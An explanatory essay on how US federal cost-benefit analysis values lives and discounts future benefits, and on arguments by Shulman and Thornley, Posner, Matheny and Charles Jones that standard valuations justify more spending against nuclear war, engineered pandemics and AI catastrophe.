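# Existential Risk Under US Government Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Why It May Still Be Neglected

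## How does the US government decide whether saving lives is worth the cost?

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's total gains with its total losses, both measured in money. US federal agencies have applied it to major regulations since 1981. Many of those regulations are meant to prevent deaths, so the agencies have had to set a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. The main federal figures now range from about $10 million to $15 million per death prevented.

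An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other disaster that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The case for reducing such risks has mostly relied on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. A smaller body of work leaves those people out. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied cost-benefit reasoning to catastrophes in 2004. More recently, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the government's standard cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive today, already supports spending far more to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The economist Charles Jones has reached a similar view about AI through a different argument. If they are right, it is odd that governments spend so little. Evaluating their claims requires some familiarity with cost-benefit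 methods, which agencies developed for things like drinking water and car safety.

### Who has to do the sums

The general duty to weigh costs against benefits comes from the president rather than Congress, through executive orders. These are written instructions to the executive branch, and a later president can cancel them. In February 1981 Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12291, which told agencies not to regulate unless the benefits to society outweighed the costs. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force with amendments.

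Clinton's test is a little softer. *Executive Order 12866 of September 30, 1993* (Federal Register) allows an agency to adopt a rule only if it has made a "reasoned determination" that the benefits "justify" the costs, but the benefits need not exceed the costs in dollars. The agency must also consider benefits it cannot quantify. It must examine the alternatives, including not regulating, and should choose the one with the largest net benefits unless a statute requires something else.

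The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), handles enforcement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*, OIRA reviews significant draft rules twice, before they are proposed and before they become final. A rule is "significant" if it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or if it raises novel legal or policy issues, which would presumably include almost any rule on advanced AI. Ballotpedia's *Significant rule* reports that President Trump recently revoked an order that had raised the threshold to $200 million, and that in February 2025 he extended OIRA review to most independent agencies, which had previously been exempt.

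The technical instructions are in a separate OMB document, Circular A-4. The 2003 edition is in force because the Trump administration reinstated it in 2025, replacing a 2023 revision. An agency following the circular describes what would happen without the rule, estimates what each alternative would change, and converts as many of those changes as it can into dollars.

When a policy's total benefits exceed its total costs, the winners could in principle compensate the losers, according to *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a public explainer from the Environmental Protection Agency. But nobody has to pay that compensation, and the totals do not show who gains and who loses. The cost-benefit test is also not always legally decisive. Only one federal environmental statute, the Safe Drinking Water Act, explicitly calls for a formal analysis of this kind, and the air quality standards provisions of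 the Clean Air Act forbid it.

Executive Order 12866 also covers only regulations. For federal programmes, OMB has a companion document, Circular A-94. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025), OMB director Russell Vought reinstated its 1992 edition. Congress can fund or refuse to fund a programme without any such analysis. This matters for catastrophes because much of what might protect people from a pandemic (vaccine development, protective equipment, laboratories that can detect an engineered pathogen) requires spending that no regulator has to approve.

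### What a statistical life is

Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard. On average one of them will die, and nobody knows which. Suppose also that each would pay up to $1,000 to be rid of the hazard. Economists call that sum a person's willingness to pay. The group as a whole would pay 10,000 × $1,000, or $10 million, and would get one fewer expected death for it. The value of a statistical life (VSL) in this group is therefore $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk gives the same answer:

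$$\text{VSL} = \frac{\$1{,}000}{1/10{,}000} = \$10 \text{ million}$$

An agency then multiplies the number of deaths a rule is expected to prevent by the dollar value of preventing each one. If a rule would prevent 50 expected deaths a year, its mortality benefits are 50 × $10 million, or $500 million a year. The rule passes on those benefits alone if it costs less than $500 million a year.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) summarises how people trade money against small risks of death. EPA says its own rules typically cut those risks by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. The VSL is not the price of a person, and it doesn't measure what anyone would pay to avoid certain death or what a society would pay to rescue a particular child. In a 2010 white paper, EPA proposed replacing the term with value per "micro-risk", meaning a one-in-a-million chance of dying, but the old name is still used.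 A VSL of $10 million is equivalent to $10 per micro-risk.

The $1,000 in the example was made up. Economists estimate real figures mostly from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that need the same skills, so researchers use data on many workers to estimate how much pay rises with the risk of death, controlling for factors such as education and industry. If two otherwise similar jobs differ by 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of death, and the riskier one pays $1,000 more, the implied VSL is again $10 million. The other method is a stated-preference survey, in which researchers describe a small reduction in risk and ask people what they would pay for it.

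Both methods have weaknesses. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and those who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than most people do. Survey respondents are spending hypothetical money, and few people have an intuitive sense of the probabilities involved. The results therefore vary widely. Circular A-4 lets each agency choose its own estimate, so agencies that rely on different studies get different numbers.

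The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with figures updated in March 2026) gives a single current value of a statistical life. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has low, central and high values, which its economist Aaron Kearsley (2026) set out in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*. EPA's value comes from *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024), an appendix to its guidelines for economic analysis.

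| Agency | Central VSL | Spread | In dollars of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | no range on its guidance page | 2025 |
| HHS (for 2026) | $14.1 million | $6.6 million to $21.5 million | 2025 |
| EPA | $10.7 million | standard deviation of $7.2 million | 2022 |

EPA's figure is lower partly because it is in older dollars and partly because it relies on older evidence. EPA fits a curve to 26 estimates, 21 from wage studies and five from surveys, all published between 1974 and 1991. They range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, points out that EPA has not brought new research into the number since 1997, and EPA concedes that the old studies may reflect outdated preferences. HHS relies on a 2016 literature review and raises its values each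 year for inflation and real earnings growth, on the view that richer people will pay more for safety. These adjustments bring its central value to $15.6 million in 2035.

Mortality benefits are proportional to the VSL, so using the HHS low value instead of the central one cuts any policy's mortality benefits by a little more than half. That could make a rule fail if its benefits only just cover its costs, but not if its benefits are ten times its costs.

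Two conventions matter more for catastrophes. First, EPA gives every death the same value, whatever the victim's age or income. It does not recommend the alternative of counting years of life instead of lives (HHS uses $611,000 for each year, with future years discounted at 3%). Second, EPA does not adjust its main estimates for whether a hazard is ordinary or catastrophic. This is one of eight features that, according to EPA, affect how people perceive a risk, but its science advisers found enough evidence to adjust only for timing and future income growth. In practice, a death in a disaster that kills millions has the same value as a death from a contaminated well, though economists have doubts about applying the VSL to such disasters.

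Two federal agencies changed how they value avoided deaths in 2026. In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the value of a statistical life (VSL) and returned to a method like that of other agencies. Its reasons included the guidance's misalignment with prevailing federal practice. EPA departed from that practice by no longer counting the value of avoided deaths and illnesses when it decides on air pollution rules. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) describes this as a break with a consensus that had lasted for decades under presidents of both parties. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) describes the new value of a life as zero. This is a fair description of how EPA treats these benefits in its air pollution rules, but an exaggeration overall, because EPA's general guidance still recommends its usual figure.

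### Benefits that come later

A safety measure usually costs money now and prevents deaths later. To compare the two, analysts shrink future amounts by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. They do it partly because money invested today would grow, and partly because people prefer to have good things sooner. A benefit B that arrives in t years, at a discount rate r, has a present value of

$$PV = \frac{B}{(1+r)^t}$$

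The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 requires agencies to do the calculation twice, using discount rates of 3% and 7% after inflation, as OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* confirms. The 3% rate reflects how people trade consumption today against consumption later, and the 7% rate reflects the return on private investment, which a regulation may displace.

At a 3% discount rate, $1 trillion of benefits ten years away is worth $744 billion today, which is $1 trillion divided by 1.03^10 (about 1.344). At 7%, the divisor is about 1.967 and the benefits are worth $508 billion. Using the higher rate therefore reduces the present value by about a third, which is substantial but rarely enough to make a policy fail a cost-benefit test.

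The discount rate matters much more when the benefits are further away. The same $1 trillion a hundred years from now is worth about $52 billion today at 3% and a little over $1 billion at 7%, a 45-fold difference. People defending spending on a danger in the next decade can therefore mostly ignore the dispute over discount rates, but those worried about the twenty-second century can't.

Agencies discount future lives saved as they do other benefits, which some people find distasteful, but growth in the value of a statistical life (VSL) partly offsets the discounting. HHS would value preventing a death in 2035 at $15.6 million before discounting. Discounted to 2026, that is about $12 million at 3% or $8.5 million at 7%, compared with $14.1 million for preventing a death now.

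### Benefits that may never come

The calculations so far assume that analysts know how many deaths a policy would prevent. For rare disasters, this number is uncertain, so analysts calculate an expected value by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

If a family's house has a 2% chance each year of a burst pipe that would do $10,000 of damage, the expected loss is 2% of $10,000, or $200 a year. A leak sensor that costs $50 a year and halves the chance to 1% would cut the expected loss to $100. The sensor is worth having because its $100 benefit exceeds its $50 cost, even though in 98 or 99 years out of 100 no pipe bursts and the family gets no return on its $50.

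Suppose the family has no idea how well the sensor works. It can still work out how effective the sensor would have to be to justify its price. Dividing the $50 cost by the $10,000 loss gives 0.005, so the sensor pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a burst by at least half a percentage point, from 2% to 1.5%. This is break-even analysis, and Circular A-4 allows for it when an agency cannot put a figure on an important benefit. Even if nobody can say precisely how much a policy reduces a risk, people can sensibly debate whether it is likely to reduce the risk by the break-even amount. They still need some evidence that it would.

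The family's break-even point is a fall of 0.5 percentage points (pp), or a quarter of the original 2% risk. Confusing these two measures can badly distort a calculation, and a claim that a programme "cuts the risk by 1%" could mean either. In a town of 100,000 people who each face a 2% risk of death, a relative cut of 1% lowers the risk by 0.02pp and prevents 20 expected deaths, worth $282 million at the HHS central value. A cut of 1pp prevents 1,000 expected deaths, worth $14.1 billion, or 50 times as much.

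### Two kinds of catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, they define an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent collapse of civilisation would also count.

The two categories overlap but are not the same. If a war killed most of humanity but the survivors rebuilt over some thousands of years, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war over a century at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only about 1 in 1,000. Conversely, AI systems that permanently took control away from humans might destroy humanity's potential while killing far fewer than 5 billion people.

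The VSL puts a price on risks of death to living people, so an analysis that counts only them depends mainly on the death toll. With a little over 8 billion people in the world, human extinction would count as roughly two-thirds worse than a catastrophe that killed 5 billion. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would see a far larger gap between the two events.

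## What does the standard calculation say about preventing a global catastrophe?

The simplest version of the calculation multiplies the value of one life by the number of people in the country. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave it in a podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021). US agencies were already willing to spend up to $4 million to save one American, so a disaster that killed all of them would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion. Shulman borrowed Toby Ord's estimate that the risk over the next century is about one in six. On those figures, lowering the risk by 1% of itself would be worth

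$$\$1{,}300 \text{ trillion} \times \frac{1}{6} \times 0.01 \approx \$2.2 \text{ trillion}$$

This relative cut lowers the risk from about 16.7% to 16.5%, or by less than 0.2 percentage points. Shulman thought that it could be achieved for far less than $2.2 trillion if the money were spent well, and that the benefits at 2021 spending levels were probably more than 1,000 times the costs.

The estimate has two obvious faults with opposite effects. First, it values a life at $4 million, well below what agencies use. At the current Department of Transportation value of $14.2 million, the $2.2 trillion becomes $7.8 trillion. Second, Shulman left out discounting. If the risk is the same in every year of the century, discounting reduces the $7.8 trillion to about $2.5 trillion at 3%, or $1.1 trillion at 7%. The original estimate is therefore roughly right at 3% and about twice the corrected figure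 at 7%.

Applying the calculation to a whole century is harder. Most of the Americans whom a catastrophe would kill in 2090 have not been born yet, so a hundred-year sum doesn't count only people alive today. Also, Ord's one-in-six estimate is for existential catastrophes, some of which would leave many people alive.

### Ten years instead of a hundred

Shulman later did the calculation more carefully with the philosopher Elliott Thornley in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. When they circulated the chapter as a working paper, Shulman was an adviser to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Thornley was a researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

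The calculation begins with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17%. A constant risk of about 1.85% per decade gives the same total risk over ten decades.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expect the world population to stay below 9 billion until 2035. An average person would therefore have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Multiplying that by the 1.85% chance of a catastrophe gives 1.03%. After allowing for Americans who will die of something else first, they put the average American's risk over the decade at about 1%. They describe this as about ten times the risk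 of dying in a car accident, but based on their figure of 41,000 road deaths a year, it is closer to eight times.

These are judgements about events that have never happened, and some are shakier than others. For example, the calculation treats every full-scale nuclear war as killing 5 billion people, though Shulman himself thinks a severe nuclear winter is less likely than the estimate the paper cites. But the value of the benefits depends on the size of the cut in percentage points, not on the 17%. The baseline risk matters only because it limits how large a cut is believable. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk, but it would be half of a 0.2% risk.

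### What the money would buy

The proposed policies are mostly spending programmes. They include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor wastewater and waterways for genetic traces of new pathogens. The nuclear proposals include taking US missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. The AI proposals would fund research on making powerful systems do what people intend, understanding how neural networks work, and governance.

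| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biden administration's 2023 biodefence request, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory covering the US | $122.4 billion |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing nuclear risk | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

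Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion and assume that the whole package would lower the risk of global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To support that number, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that resemble ours but differ in the things we are unsure about, with each possibility as common as our evidence warrants. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds. They call this a low bar, and perhaps it is, but the thought experiment only restates the assumption in a form that is easier to picture, without giving an independent reason to believe it. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail.

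The rest is standard agency method. A 0.1pp cut in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by 5/9 of that, or about 0.055pp. Across 330 million people, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths. They value each one at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used in 2021:

$$181{,}500 \times \$7 \text{ million} \approx \$1.27 \text{ trillion}$$

They then discount the total at 7%, the higher official rate, as if all the benefits came at the end of the decade and all the costs at the start:

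$$\frac{\$1.27 \text{ trillion}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646 \text{ billion}$$

The package passes the cost-benefit test, with benefits about 1.6 times its cost. Nearly every input biases the result against the package. For instance, if the benefits arrived evenly over the ten years, the same calculation would put them at about $890 billion.

The calculation also leaves out almost everyone the package might save, because it counts only Americans. Reducing the chance of a disaster that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points means 5 million fewer expected deaths worldwide, and Americans are under 4% of them. The calculation also omits the value of preventing disasters that would kill fewer than 5 billion. Shulman and Thornley suggest that preventing a death from nuclear winter or an engineered plague should count for more than preventing a traffic death, citing proposals by EPA and the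 UK Treasury to place a higher value on preventing cancer deaths. EPA's main estimate makes no such adjustment, so it is better left out of a calculation meant to follow current practice.

### Their preferred estimate is much bolder

Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic than one of 0.1 points. At the central 2021 value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the larger cut would produce benefits of $8.05 trillion, a little over 20 times the cost.

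The ratio of 20 depends on the package reducing risk by 0.5pp, which is more than a quarter of the decade's entire risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Ord's century figures convert to about 1.05% per decade for AI, 0.5% for nuclear war and 0.3% for engineered pandemics. About 94% of the itemised money goes to biological threats. Even if that money eliminated all of the 0.3%, the other 0.2pp would have to come from the $20 billion for AI and nuclear work. The paper would put the pandemic figure higher, since Ord's 3% for the century leaves out pandemics from which humanity eventually recovers. A 0.5pp reduction is not impossible, but the 0.1pp version deserves most of the attention.

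Someone could reasonably doubt the whole package and still accept the AI spending, which needs a much smaller proportional reduction in risk to justify its cost. On the cautious inputs, the $10 billion for AI pays for itself if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0016 percentage points, less than 1/600 of the AI risk that Ord's figures imply. The biological programmes cost about $300 billion and would need to remove around 15% of the corresponding pandemic risk to do the same.

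### Counting only people alive now

Even a ten-year calculation includes some people who do not exist yet, since children born before 2035 would also be at risk. Using population projections and life tables, Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the American years of life saved by averting a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people alive in 2025. Eighty percent of $646 billion is $517 billion, so the package still passes the cost-benefit test if only benefits to those people are counted.

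A stricter check values years of life instead of using the VSL. Health economists often cite a threshold of $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, meaning a year of life in good health. That figure dates from the mid-1990s and exceeds $100,000 when updated for inflation and economic growth. At $100,000 per year, discounted at 7%, the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is worth $412 billion, slightly more than its $400 billion cost.

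The package no longer clearly passes when the two checks are combined. If only people alive today count and a year of life is worth $100,000, the benefits fall to about $330 billion, which is less than the rounded cost and barely more than the itemised one. At $50,000 a year, the package as a whole fails by a wide margin, though Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would still pass. However, these thresholds come from medical spending and are far below the $611,000 that HHS uses, although HHS's discounting makes the comparison rough.

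*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* gives a separate, admittedly rough estimate of about $10,000 per life-year, counting only the benefits to present people. At that price, existential risk work is worse value than the best global health programmes but good value by the standards of American medicine. Dividing the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package by the life-years it would save gives about $49,000 per life-year if it reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points and just under $10,000 if it reduces the risk by 0.5 points, before discounting. The agreement at 0.5 points is weak confirmation, because both figures depend on guesses about how much spending would reduce the risk.

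### The sum with today's values

The Department of Transportation has raised its value of a statistical life by a fifth since 2021, from $11.8 million to $14.2 million. The table holds expected deaths at 181,500 and the cost at $400 billion, and varies only the value of a statistical life and the discount rate. The last column gives the reduction in catastrophe risk at which the benefits equal the cost.

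| Value per life | Discount rate | Worth of a 0.1pp cut | Break-even cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.6 million (HHS low value for 2026) | 7% | $609 billion | 0.07pp |
| $7 million (low transport value, 2021) | 7% | $646 billion | 0.06pp |
| $11.8 million (central transport value, 2021) | 3% | $1.6 trillion | 0.025pp |
| $14.2 million (current transport value) | 7% | $1.3 trillion | 0.03pp |
| $14.2 million (current transport value) | 3% | $1.9 trillion | 0.02pp |

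Part of the rise in the VSL is inflation, which also raises the cost of programmes. But adding a fifth to the $319.6 billion to account for this gives about $385 billion, still under the $400 billion that Shulman and Thornley allowed for.

These calculations are probably most useful for break-even analysis. Nobody can say with any confidence that the package would lower the risk by 0.1pp, or by any other amount. People can more usefully argue about whether $400 billion of vaccines, monitoring, arms control and safety research would remove between 1% and 4% of a 1.85% risk, the range implied by the last column.

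The result depends on the US being both large and rich. On the cautious inputs, the same 0.1pp cut would be worth $129 billion to a country with the same VSL and a fifth of the US population, so that country could justify paying a share of the $400 billion but not all of it. The US would also gain from sharing costs. On the same inputs, a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1pp would be too expensive for the US alone but worth the money for a group of countries. Cost-sharing agreements are hard to reach even when every party would benefit, so the $400 billion package has the advantage of not needing one.

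### Posner and Matheny

Richard Posner tried this before Shulman and Thornley did. His 2004 book, *Catastrophe*, covered asteroid impacts, climate change, bioterrorism and a hypothetical accident in a particle accelerator. In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) credits Posner with a persuasive case that all four deserved more attention than they were getting. Posner dismissed superintelligent machines, which he thought would need decades of scientific progress before they became a threat.

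Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, less than half of Shulman's figure for the loss of Americans alone. The Mises Institute quoted Posner's figure in a hostile review as an unintentional reductio ad absurdum of the whole method. It works out at less than $100,000 for each person then alive, although Posner drew on research that, as The Harvard Crimson reported, gave a median value of about $7 million for American workers in the prime of life.

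The accelerator case also shows that putting a dollar value on extinction is of little help when its probability is unknown. Some physicists had considered whether a collision might create a stable form of "strange" matter that would convert the Earth into a sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely. According to Parson, a team at the European laboratory CERN put the upper bound at 1 in 500 million per year, while the main bound from the American laboratory Brookhaven was 1 in 500,000. If extinction is valued at $600 trillion, the expected loss is at most $1.2 million a year on CERN's bound and $1.2 billion on Brookhaven's.

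Posner's lecture for Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* was partly about how to modify agencies' ordinary methods. Parson found the general framework in Posner's book thin and unevenly applied, and thought the book's good conclusions rested on separate arguments for each risk. Shulman and Thornley partly avoid this complaint by using one calculation for everything, with published government values, though the size of the risk reduction is still a judgement.

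The other main forerunner is Jason Matheny, who used asteroids as his example. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that ordinary valuations of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence, even if humanity were going to die out within a generation anyway. This is plausible given the estimates of the time. Parson gives 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths a year from asteroids, almost all from the largest and rarest impacts. At $7 million per death, that is $7 billion to $70 billion a year.

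But Matheny's main argument, in *Reducing the risk of human extinction* (2007), counted the value of all the human lives that would follow if extinction were prevented. On that basis, protection from asteroids looked cheap, at about $2.50 per year of life saved in the Lifeboat Foundation's summary. Shulman and Thornley object to comparing numbers like this with government thresholds. The thresholds reflect what people will pay to protect themselves and their contemporaries, so an analyst who counts the value of trillions of future lives can make nearly any precaution pass.

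### Why leave future generations out?

Longtermism holds that improving humanity's long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Many longtermists would say that a calculation about living Americans misses most of what is bad about extinction. Shulman and Thornley don't deny this, but they object to what would happen if a government based its budget on it. They use the term "strong longtermist policy" for a programme that starts from the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed.

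The trouble with that premise is that it has no obvious limit. The same RealClearScience article describes a calculation that values every present and future life at only $50,000. At that value, extinction would cost $150 quintillion, which would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the world's annual economic output.

No one is proposing this goal, but Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that adopted it would find many expensive ways to pursue it. It could pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build self-sufficient colonies of isolated residents trained to restart civilisation. It could raise taxes on consumption and cut Social Security, medical care and parks. Voters would remove such a government from office. A policy based on willingness to pay mostly avoids this problem because it rarely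 makes people pay much more than the protection is worth to them.

A longtermist could fairly reply that believing future people matter does not commit anyone to unlimited sacrifice, any more than believing foreigners matter does. Elected leaders act on ideals as well as their voters' interests, and people often admire them for it. This seems right, and it means that "overshooting" is a problem for one version of longtermism rather than for concern about the future in general. But unlike cost-benefit analysis, moderate versions of longtermism don't give a budget office a standard for how much risk reduction $1 billion has to buy.

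Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermists should commit to the cost-benefit standard so that others can trust them. People who suspect that longtermists would sacrifice the present for the future have good reason to keep them out of power. Longtermists should therefore not lobby quietly for more spending once they have won what the standard supports, though they would remain free to persuade the public to care more about the future.

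### Refuges and altruistic willingness to pay

This last option matters because some protections would do little for people alive today. The main example is a refuge, a well-supplied shelter where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. A refuge would save only a tiny share of the population, so it does badly in a calculation based on deaths among people alive now, even though it might prevent human extinction.

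Shulman and Thornley propose counting what they call altruistic willingness to pay, the amount people would give up to uphold their moral commitments. They take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people suffer a real loss when something they care about morally is damaged, and that agencies should count this loss. If 330 million Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley think this would be enough for extensive refuges.

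There are precedents. In a 2010 rule on disabled access, the Justice Department noted that even if people who don't use wheelchairs valued access for others at only pennies each, the benefits would justify the costs. In justifying a 2012 prison rule, it also estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected an Interior Department measure of environmental damage because it ignored the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

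Economists' standard reason for leaving altruism out of cost-benefit analysis is that people who care about their neighbours care about their neighbours' costs as well as their benefits, and the two cancel out. This reasoning doesn't apply to a refuge built by the present generation, because future generations would benefit from it without paying for it. Relying on charity to fund refuges doesn't work well either, because many people will contribute only if they know that others are contributing too.

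The weak point is the $5, which is an illustration and not a survey result. Shulman and Thornley's evidence concerns moral opinions. In one study, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that the future would be much better than the present. Opinions that change this much with the framing may be open to persuasion, as Shulman and Thornley hope, but they are a poor guide to what anyone would pay.

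### How much safety would this give up?

Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. One reason is that the best measures against AI and engineered pandemics already pass a standard cost-benefit test. Another is that each measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak reduces this risk by 0.5 percentage points, and so does an early-warning system that halves the chance of an outbreak becoming an existential catastrophe. But once one is in place, adding the other reduces the risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

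People may be willing to pay less to prevent one disaster when they face less risk from others. The American Economic Association, describing research on societies that face several possible disasters, gives the example of asteroid defence in a world that has solved climate change. Deflecting an asteroid would be as hard as before, but people would pay somewhat less for it because they would face less background risk.

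The size of the cost-benefit budget also supports the claim. With the current VSL and a 3% discount rate, spending up to about $19 trillion for each percentage point of risk removed would pass the standard test. A government that had funded every precaution below that price would have few cheap ones left. Shulman and Thornley estimated, in a figure that is now dated, that the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI.

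Still, they assert this more than they demonstrate it. Their main illustration is a graph of interventions whose positions they describe as provisional and not to scale, and they don't estimate how much risk the rejected measures would have removed. The claim is also in tension with their own $400 billion budget. A proper analysis assesses each part of a package, and an average benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 may conceal parts that cost more than they return. Suppose the most effective $200 billion achieves nine-tenths of the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. On the cautious inputs, it produces benefits of about $581 billion, while the other $200 billion produces only $65 billion and should not go ahead. If returns diminish more steeply, a cost-benefit policy gives up less safety but can also justify less of the $400 billion.

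In this example, the policy forgoes a 0.01 percentage point reduction in risk. That is a small fraction of the total risk, but it amounts to 500,000 expected deaths worldwide. Longtermists, who also consider later generations, will not call it negligible, so the disagreement about values that Shulman and Thornley hoped to set aside returns.

Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 50 times the chance of an existential catastrophe from one, so an analysis based on present lives would spend more on preventing nuclear war than a longtermist would. Shulman and Thornley think that moving the extra money to AI and pandemics would achieve little, because the best projects there would already be funded. This is fairly convincing for research grants, which can run out of good applicants, but less so for slowing down a dangerous technology, which they list among the burdens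 of a strong longtermist policy. If slowing AI development would reduce risk much more than safety research can, a policy without a slowdown might be much less safe. Whether an analysis based on present lives would rule out a slowdown depends on what people alive today would lose by waiting.

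## How much would economic models spend on AI risk, and what if caution delays AI's benefits?

Shulman and Thornley drew up a list of programmes and checked whether it was worth the money. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones instead asked what share of its income a country should spend on making AI safer if people cared only about their own lives.

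The paper starts with COVID-19, which killed 1.3 million Americans. Jones puts this at roughly 0.3% of the population, though it is closer to 0.4%. The country lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid infection. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade or two, so giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce that risk might be reasonable.

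Jones admits that the comparison is loose. Nobody chose 4% as the right amount, and an earlier paper by Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. Also, staying at home reduces infections, but nobody knows how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk from AI.

A simpler calculation uses the VSL. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, this comes to a little over 5% of income a year. But that would be the right budget only if the money removed the whole risk.

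### The one-period model

To allow for spending that only partly works, Jones uses a model with a single decision. A typical person has an income, spends some of it on safety and consumes the rest. At the end of the period, humanity either dies out or survives, and survival is more likely if people have spent more. The best budget is the one at which the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar of consumption. This gives a short rule:

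$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, so the left side is safety spending relative to consumption. The first term on the right, η, measures the effectiveness of spending as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is δ, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption.

For v, Jones divides $10 million by average consumption of $56,000 and gets about 180. The risk is 1%, and effectiveness is 0.01, so 1% more spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The rule then gives

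$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%$$

In dollars, this is 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 per person and $330 billion for the whole country. The assumed effectiveness looks modest, because if it stayed at 0.01, doubling the safety budget would lower the risk only from 1% to about 0.993%.

Spending becomes less effective as it grows, because the easier work gets done first. The full model therefore replaces the 0.01 with a curve on which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, and some of the risk remains however much people spend.

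| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no safety spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that money could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline assumptions, Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best budget falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if it is 2%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best budget is 5.9%. Caring about one future generation as large as the present one raises the best budget from the baseline to 29.5%.

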